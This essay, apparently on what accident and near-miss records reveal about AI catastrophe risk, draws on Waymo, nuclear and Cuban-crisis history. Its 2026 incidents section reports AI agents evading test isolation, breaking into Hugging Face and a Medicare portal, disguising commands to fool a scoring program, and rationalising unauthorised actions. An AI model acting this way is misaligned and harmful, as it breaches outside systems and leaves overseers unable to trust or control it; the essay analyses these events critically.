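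The evidence on injuries is much stronger. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and others at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than with human drivers. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

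The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, published its own comparison in July 2026. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo had 64 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 203, a gap far too large to be chance. The rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company supplied its mileage.

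We can now reasonably say that Waymo's cars crash and injure people less often than human drivers do in most of the cities where they operate. Nobody has yet shown from deaths alone that they kill fewer people, and the results cover only Waymo's cars.

### What makes cars measurable

In 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crash that caused a serious or fatal injury, where an average driver would have had about 1.2. That is weak evidence that Waymo is safer, since an average driver would also have had none about 30% of the time. But Waymo also had 86% fewer crashes with any injury and 94% fewer that set off an airbag, and both differences are statistically significant. The less severe crashes gave a clear result early, years before the worst ones could have.

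This is possible because minor crashes are frequent enough to count, human drivers provide a baseline of about 222 billion miles in the institute's cities and periods, and the fleet accumulates miles quickly. Extra miles help because people want to know the rate per mile and can compare it with the human rate. With AI, people mostly want to know the chance of a catastrophe in a year. More use adds trials, but it also adds opportunities for harm in the coming year, and there is no human rate per conversation to compare with.

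Even with cars, minor crashes are an imperfect guide to deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction Kusano and colleagues found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Driverless cars therefore have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, and may have a different ratio of deaths to minor crashes. Researchers can at least measure that ratio for human drivers, but for AI nobody knows how many small incidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two have the same causes.

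### When the next trial is unlike the last

All of these formulas assume that each trial resembles the ones before it, so that the hundredth patient has the same operation as the first and a mile driven next year is like a mile driven last year. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini concedes that such assumptions are "normally wrong" for cars, but he thinks the calculation is useful because a claim that the evidence can't support under the best conditions is certainly too optimistic under real ones. This is a good reason to use the formulas against people who claim too much, and the figures of 73 and 600 years are best understood in that way.

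A car may need to drive many more miles without a death after a change. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support their claim, and then received new software. If the assessor was 99% sure that the new version was no worse, the car needed another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor was only 80% sure, the car needed another 170 million, more than the original version had needed in total. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

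Frontier AI changes much more than road hazards do. Developers release new models every few months, and abilities can jump from one model to the next, as hacking ability did with Claude Mythos Preview. Companies also let models do new things, such as make payments, and attackers adapt to each new safeguard.

Suppose that, because of all this, each year's record counts half as much a year later. The latest year counts in full, the one before it as half a year, the one before that as a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches two years, however long the record lasts. The upper bound on the annual risk, at 95% confidence, would then never fall below 78%.

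Growth in use weakens the record further. If the risk per use stays the same but use doubles every year, three clean years contain seven units of exposure (1 + 2 + 4) and the next year will contain eight. The upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is then 97%, instead of the 63% it would be with constant use.

Change can also make AI safer, if safeguards improve faster than dangerous abilities grow. The old record then overstates the present risk, and relying on it is cautious. But people can't tell from the record whether the risk is rising or falling, so they have to test the new models.

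Engineers have looked for ways to carry evidence across changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment to limit the harm from early failures and expands it as safe operation accumulates. AI developers do something similar when they release a model to a few organisations first. This works well for faults that show up in small deployments, but a good record among hand-picked customers is poor evidence about misuse after a general release.

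### How much a clean record is still worth

Even weak evidence counts for something, and the clean record counts for quite a lot against the view that the danger was extreme. The table shows how strongly the record favours an annual risk of 1% over various higher risks, assuming that nothing changes.

| Higher annual risk | After 3 clean years | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
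| 10% | 1.3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.9 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 | about 600 to 1 |
| 50% | 7.8 to 1 | over 900 to 1 | overwhelming |

Someone who was undecided in 2023 between an annual risk of 1% and one of 20% should now give the lower figure a probability of about 65%. Someone undecided between 1% and 5% should give the lower figure about 53% now and about 60% after ten clean years. The clean record is therefore some evidence of a lower risk, but ignoring it is a small error unless the person also thinks the risk is very high.

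If each year's record loses half its value as evidence with every year that passes, even a 20% annual risk is hard to rule out, because no clean record, however long, could favour 1% over 20% by more than about 1.5 to 1. Anyone who wants the record to count for more should therefore explain, with an argument about AI rather than about statistics, why last year's models are a good guide to next year's.

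Such disputes move slowly even when a forecaster gives a date. Paul Christiano put a 15% chance on a catastrophic loss of control in the three years to September 2029. If none has happened by then, that clean record will be only about 1.18 times as likely on the view that such a catastrophe was impossible as on Christiano's forecast.

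## What incidents short of catastrophe show

Waymo's safety record became informative because people could count minor crashes as well as deaths. AI has also had incidents short of catastrophe. In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into the computers of outside companies and governments, and attackers apparently used AI to disrupt public services. None of these events met the legal definition of a catastrophe, but they still provide evidence about AI safety.

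The incidents are better evidence about the danger than the absence of a catastrophe is. They are weaker evidence about whether safeguards work, because developers discovered many of them only by searching their own logs, and because nobody has a tested way to tell how close any of them came to disaster. People also tend to mistake near misses, incidents that could have become catastrophes but did not, for successes.

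### Four incidents in 2026

The most serious known case began in May inside OpenAI, which was training and testing agents that it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some agents began leaving messages for others on a shared internal server, and some found a way online. In early July their activity crashed the server. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they got into Hugging Face using login details that people had left exposed on the internet. There they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

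Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were only trying to do well on a test of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most had already found the answers by cheating, but they inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got them, so they looked for ways to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

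OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The three models responded differently:

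- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour before the site that hosted it removed it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
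- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

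On 26 November a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Staff took online services down as a precaution, and some were still offline days later, though pensions and benefits were paid as usual. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "AI-enabled".

| Incident | Who noticed it | Delay before the victim knew | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
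| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days | Hugging Face's response, and agents that were after a test score |
| Three outside organisations | Anthropic, in a later review | Roughly three months for the earliest | Removal of the package in one case, and the model stopping in another |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | 83 days | Apparently only the agent's narrow task |
| Department for Work and Pensions | The government | None reported | Staff who took services offline |

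### How an incident gets into the record

At the end of June 2026, the public record included none of the first three incidents, although agents had already broken into the Medicare portal and at least one of the organisations that Anthropic later identified. The incidents were missing because nobody had searched for them.

Victims do not reliably notice intrusions. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face did notice, and publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the company's agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we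 have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Developers can miss incidents too. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July crash didn't know what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Logs may also become less trustworthy. The outside investigators found agents disguising one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The disguises were crude and meant to fool the scoring program, but they would also have misled a person reading the transcript.

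The number of known incidents can rise quickly once a developer looks for them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, and The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported that Hugging Face remained the most severe case OpenAI had found. The review goes back only to November 2025. A jump in known incidents during the summer of 2026 is therefore partly the result of more searching, and it can't show whether incidents became more common.

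A company that detects an incident can still choose not to disclose it. In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the company then acknowledged that it had not disclosed this and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers thought OpenAI had known for some time, because the posts stopped abruptly after people linked to the company visited the site, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has a fair point, reported by CTech, that no established standard said what it should disclose. But when each company decides what to disclose, those that disclose least will seem to have the cleanest records. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told SBS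 News' *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

### Deciding whether AI was involved

Attribution matters because an event counts as an AI catastrophe only if people conclude that AI contributed to it. The published evidence that AI was used in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is thin. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first told a committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that they "suggested" it, and ordinary automated tools are fast too. The government has named neither a suspect nor the agency that made the assessment, and Burnham didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The claim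 also suited his case, because he was arguing to the committee that AI had reached a "tipping point", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. It may still be right, since investigators could have seen evidence that they haven't published.

Officials reached the opposite conclusion about attacks on supermarket refrigerators. In October, and again at the start of November, hackers took control of fridges and freezers across Europe and warmed them, some to 50°C. The second wave affected supermarkets in at least nine countries, according to *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026). The attacks spoiled tons of food and caused millions of euros in damage. The hackers got in through old equipment connected to the internet, some of it still using the manufacturer's default password. Paul Chichester of Britain's National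 Cyber Security Centre said "this wasn't an AI attack", and a Darktrace executive said there was no evidence of AI and that the techniques did not require it, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*.

That is probably right, but an attack that didn't need AI could still have used it. A person or a program can log in with a default password, so the victim's records may look the same either way. The best place to look for signs of AI would be the attackers' own computers, but investigators had not identified the attackers. If an attack like this had destroyed a billion dollars' worth of food, nobody would have had the evidence to tell whether it was an AI catastrophe.

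### What developers must report

The new laws fill only part of this gap. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include catastrophes and a few lesser events. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act also impose reporting duties.

| Rule | What a developer must report short of a catastrophe | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, that kills or injures someone; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
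| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and, under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type |

Short of a catastrophe, the two American laws mostly require a report only if somebody is hurt. The exception is California's clause on deception, the closest the state comes to requiring reports of near misses. It might cover the Hugging Face attack, because agents disguised their commands and got round OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could argue that the agents were deceiving a scoring program rather than their developer, or that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. The clause would almost certainly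 not cover the Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt, because OpenAI has described an agent that broke into a website, not one that deceived the company.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have required developers to report more near misses. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if the episode gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

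The EU's duty to report cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face breach more naturally, but the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during such testing, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Under all three laws, reports go to a public authority, and none of the laws is designed to make a developer warn the organisation that its agent broke into. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

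In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition over what he called "at least 80 cyber incidents". His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI says it has been transparent, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If the state has to sue to learn what happened, outsiders are unlikely to be able to judge how serious the incidents were.

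### Danger or ordinary faults

On one reading, these incidents reveal a danger that earlier warnings had only predicted. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A failure of alignment means that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test, but they cooperated without permission, found previously unknown flaws and kept going after noting that their actions were "arguably unauthorized".

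On the other reading, ordinary engineering faults caused the incidents and ordinary precautions contained them. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argues that follow-up analyses found flaws in oversight and engineering rather than mysterious new abilities, and that known security practices can deal with them. It recommends "prudence more than panic". Anthropic also considers its own three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and the newest of the three was the one that stopped. OpenAI similarly attributes another incident in one of Irregular's tests to a misconfigured connection and a basic security flaw. Supporters of this reading can add that a software registry removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, and that the British government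 had a "well-rehearsed plan" for an attack like the one in November.

Ordinary faults explain the Anthropic cases well but the Hugging Face case badly. Anthropic had left a way out open, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own, and did so again after staff closed the first routes. Even where the explanation fits, it offers limited reassurance, because ordinary faults can still cause disasters, as the faulty seal that destroyed Challenger did. If misconfigured connections and weak passwords are common, as the refrigerator attacks suggest, a safeguard that depends on everyone configuring everything correctly will often fail.

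A likelihood ratio can express the disagreement. Suppose a year with an incident as serious as the Hugging Face one has an 80% probability if frontier AI is dangerous and a 20% probability if it was never going to cause a catastrophe. The incident then favours danger by 4 to 1. Someone who thinks careless testing would produce such incidents even with fairly harmless models might raise the second probability to 60%, which reduces the ratio to about 1.3 to 1. These probabilities are guesses, but even the sceptic's ratio is slightly larger than the 1.16 to 1 by which three years without a catastrophe favoured the view that the rules were unnecessary over the view that we were lucky.

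Incidents are less informative about whether safeguards work, and it is most useful to ask what stopped each one. Staff in Britain carried out a plan, and a registry's security system removed a malicious package. Both count in favour of precautions, though neither precaution belonged to an AI developer or came from an AI law. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after which the company began stopping the tests, but most of the attack on Hugging Face had happened by 13 July. Nothing seems to have stopped the agent in the Medicare case. The harm was small because the agent was looking for spending statistics, and with a different task it might have looked for something else.

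### Weighting a near miss

A simple count of near misses treats a guessed password and a takeover of dozens of servers as equal. A better method is to weight each incident by the chance that it would have become a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up after reviewers urged it to learn more from how reactors operated.

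When a power company reports a fault, the programme's analysts use a mathematical model of that reactor that lists its safety systems and how often each one fails. They mark the systems that failed in the real event as failed, leave the others at their usual rates, and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator fails one time in 50, and the crew would then fail to restore power in time one time in ten, the event had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the core.

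The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it raises it by at least one in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining in one spot. The lining held and no radiation escaped, so a count of accidents would have missed the event. The Commission's analysts estimated that it had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

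Combining the weights gives the overall risk. If ten incidents each had an independent 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the probability that none did is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the probability of at least one catastrophe was about 10%. Most people would consider that a serious risk, but it would usually leave a record with no catastrophes.

The table repeats this for other chances and for 80 incidents, the number that California alleges.

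| Chance that each incident would become a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in 10 incidents | Chance of at least one in 80 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 5% | 40% | 98% |

Near misses also make the clean record more informative. If each of the 80 incidents had carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one every time would have been only about 2%, so 5% is probably too high. By the rule of three, 80 incidents without a catastrophe put the average chance below about 4%. Most of the 80 were probably far less dangerous than that, but a few could have been much more dangerous without raising the average above 4%.

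The nuclear programme's first results came from a 1982 study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The study used precursors from 1969 to 1979, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Even the lower figure was over 30 times higher than the estimate in the government's main earlier study, which was about 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. The nuclear industry disputed the new estimate. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, although about seven would be expected at the lower rate. Probably the estimate was too high and the changes that followed Three Mile Island also made reactors much safer, but the preparedness paradox makes it hard to say how much of the difference each explains.

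### Why nobody can do this for AI yet

Nuclear analysts can weight an event because they know which barriers remained and how often each one fails. For the Hugging Face incident to cause a billion-dollar loss, at least three more things would have had to happen: the agents pursued something destructive, they gained far more access than they did, and nobody noticed until it was too late. One reasonable person might put the chances of these at 5%, 20% and 50%, for a combined 0.5%. Another might put them at 20%, 50% and 80%, for a combined 8%. Ten such incidents would have carried about a 5% chance of at least one catastrophe by the first estimate and 57% by the second, and there are no data on how such barriers perform that could show which estimate is closer.

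The first of the three is the hardest. Engineers can measure how often a generator fails, but what an agent would have done with more access depends on its goals and instructions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to examine whether agents would have been willing to do worse under different circumstances, and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. Outsiders have so far had limited means of finding out. OpenAI set the terms of the review of the Hugging Face attack and limited it to roughly the week of the breach, Fortune reported. The company has since given four outside evaluators, including METR, deeper access to its models and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

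There is also no natural unit to count. Some 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together, so their chances of causing a catastrophe were not independent, and it makes more sense to treat the attack as one incident. The same may be true of several break-ins caused by the same flaw in one model. Weighting an incident by its chance of becoming a catastrophe also requires assumptions about what could have gone differently. Dario Amodei's claim that a more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage may be a good reason to worry about the next incident, but it is not an estimate of how likely the Hugging Face attack was to become a catastrophe. People who try to judge how close the world came to nuclear war have the same difficulty.

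The best available substitute is to run the same situation many times in a controlled setting. The UK's AI Security Institute did something like this when it ran one challenge 122 times with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the news agency AAP. Ten runs, or about 8%, included actions that nobody had authorized. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm, but by the rule of three the chance of harm could still be up to about 2.5% per run. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is far below the institute's 8%, mostly because the institute counted any unauthorized action while Anthropic looked for outside break-ins, though the tasks differed too. Both rates can be calculated because the number of runs is known, which is not true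 for a list of 80 incidents.

Experimenters could repeat such a test while changing one condition at a time, for example by giving the agents more access or a task that rewards damage. That would replace some of the guesses in the Hugging Face calculation with measured frequencies. But the tests could not measure how likely real defenders are to notice in time, and a model might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

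### How people learn the wrong lesson

Even a correctly weighted near miss may not make people more careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, define a near miss as a success in which chance played a critical part in averting failure. Their 2008 paper *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* and their 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article with Peter Madsen describe experiments on how people respond to near misses.

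In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space contractors rated a fictional manager who, under time pressure, had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some read that his spacecraft worked, some that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of how the sun happened to be aligned with it, and some that it was lost. People rated the manager's decisions and leadership about as highly when luck had saved the spacecraft as when nothing had gone wrong, even though they had read that it was luck. This is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

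Another experiment tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was 95% likely. Such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half the participants learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed, and the other half learned nothing about past storms. About 75% of the first group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the second.

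Both groups gave the risk as 40% when asked, so the drivers had become more comfortable with the danger without concluding that it was smaller. Past survival could have been a reason to lower their estimate. At a 40% risk per storm, for instance, a rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time, so if it did survive them, the true risk might be lower. But the drivers behaved more like the managers who kept approving Shuttle launches than like people updating on evidence. The rover was imaginary and the participants had nothing to lose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real decisions. However, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found the same pattern with hurricanes, where people who knew of earlier lucky escapes were less likely to buy flood insurance.

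In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), the three researchers later found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

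Both interpretations appeared in 2026. In early July, OpenAI's staff treated the agents' activity largely as a server failure. They repaired the server and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI then called the attack a warning shot, delayed some training and tightened its controls. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff marked the Medicare breach as "low" in impact. The rating was accurate about the result, since nobody had found any sign that the agent took patients' records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have rated the event by what the same agent, with the same access, might have done if its task had been something other than medical spending.

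## What survivors can learn from having survived

Nuclear weapons have a much longer record than frontier AI and more frightening near misses, yet experts still disagree about why nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Dangers that could kill everybody raise a further problem, because nobody would be left to record such a catastrophe and so no record that people can study contains one. Some scientists concluded that survivors can therefore learn very little about these dangers from having survived, but that conclusion seems mostly wrong. The problem also barely affects catastrophes of the size that the AI laws describe.

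### Why there has been no nuclear war

The usual explanation is deterrence, the threat of retaliation so devastating that nobody dares to attack. This corresponds to the view that AI rules are effective. Deterrence faced its hardest test in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments reached a settlement within two weeks. Ward Wilson, a critic of deterrence, writes in Arms Control Wonk (2013) that its supporters think it "might have bent" but "didn't break". According to Hatfield's *Luck in war* (2013), Donald Rumsfeld, twice the American defense secretary, credited victory in the Cold War to courage and resolve rather than luck.

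Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that both sides had "absolutely lucked out". *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and Pelopidas, 2023) supports him with counterfactual history, which changes a detail of the past and works out what would probably have followed. It concludes that the risk of unintended and runaway escalation was higher than people generally assume. Wilson's main example of luck concerns the American plans to invade Cuba. Officials in Washington did not know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons.

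The outcomes of two nuclear close calls each depended on a single officer. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. One of the men aboard later said that the captain, thinking war might have begun, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

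Supporters of deterrence can cite both men as evidence for their view, because deterrence should make people afraid of starting a nuclear war. The disagreement is about what other officers would have done in their place. If nine out of ten officers would have shown the same restraint, the chance of at least one wrong decision in the two incidents was 19%.

John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks fears about AI are the latest in a long line of false alarms, has argued since the 1980s that a major war was unlikely with or without nuclear weapons. In his view, the superpowers had both won the Second World War, were fairly content with the result and did not want to fight another, even with conventional weapons. He compares a nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and a conventional one to a jump from the fifth. The first is worse, but people who enjoy life won't do either. The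 parallel explanation for the absence of AI catastrophes is that they are unlikely with or without rules, which makes the rules unnecessary.

The absence of nuclear war is a weak test of these views. Rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 5% throughout, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been only about 2%. At a 1% risk the chance would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. People who credit luck must therefore mean a risk of perhaps 1% or 2% a year, or a higher one concentrated in a few years such as 1962. The record is only twice as likely at a 0.1% risk as at a 1% risk, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure.

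The history of the crisis is better evidence, and it counts against the strongest version of Mueller's view. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how, as more information emerged, recent histories have tended to treat the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe rather than an American victory. The history also complicates the case for deterrence. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, quotes President Kennedy's regret on 16 October that he had publicly ruled out Soviet missiles in Cuba: "Last month I should have said we don't care." Having made the threat, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. Mueller can still reply that both leaders backed down quickly because neither wanted a war. Nobody can rerun 1962 to find out how often they would have failed to avoid one, so the argument depends on rough estimates, as does the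 question of how close the Hugging Face attack came to disaster.

### The anthropic shadow

A nuclear war in 1962 would have left people to write its history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the past is a misleading guide to events that would leave nobody. Their title refers to catastrophes that people could not find in their own past, because those catastrophes would have prevented them from existing. This is a form of observation selection, in which the evidence people can have depends on the conditions that allow them to exist. The paper applies the argument mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids and exploding stars.

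Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, then out of 1,000 copies of the Earth, the volcano erupts on 500 and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 Earths without an eruption, so geologists could study the past on 550 Earths, and only 50 of these, or 9%, would have had an eruption. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, no geologist would ever find one, however frequent they were, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

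Ćirković and colleagues criticise a well-known argument about particle accelerators. Some physicists had wondered whether a high-energy collision could make the vacuum of space collapse into a different state, which would destroy the Earth and much else. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays, which collide at much higher energies, had struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without causing such a collapse. Ćirković and colleagues answer that we could not have observed anything else, because a collapse would have left no one here to observe it.

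*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tries to get around this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such events were frequent, almost all intelligent civilisations would arise much earlier than ours did, before a catastrophe reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, so the events must be rare. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this method puts the rate of vacuum collapse in our galaxy at less than one in a billion per year.

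### What survivors know

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic of the 550 Earths but denies that it makes the historical record unreliable. The calculation assumes a known risk and works out what survivors would find, but real survivors don't know the risk. They have to infer it from two pieces of evidence, the geological record and the fact that life survived long enough for somebody to read it.

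Suppose geologists have an 11-million-year record with one eruption. The obvious estimate is a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption per million years. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would object that the true chance could be 1 in 2, because survivors in that more dangerous world would also typically find about one eruption in 11 million years. The table compares these two chances, still assuming that people survive an eruption 10% of the time.

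| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives for 11 million years | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that the record of a surviving world (second row) makes a higher risk more probable than it first seems. But survival itself (first row) is much stronger evidence for the lower risk. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so people with a long record should estimate a rate close to the one they observe.

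He explains the cancellation with the example of a dog that usually barks when a coin lands heads. If you hear no barking, you should suspect that there were few heads. But if you counted the heads yourself, the dog's silence is no further evidence about whether the coin is biased. Likewise, once geologists have counted the eruptions, knowing that none was fatal doesn't change their estimate of how often eruptions happen.

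The theory of the anthropic shadow gets much of its appeal from examples like this one. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notices that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. That is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already reached 100. If the researcher had picked ten children at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas argues that we should not assume our position is like the first case. He imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth and knows everything we know about its past. The Martian would have existed whatever happened here, so it can treat the Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same information has no reason to conclude otherwise.

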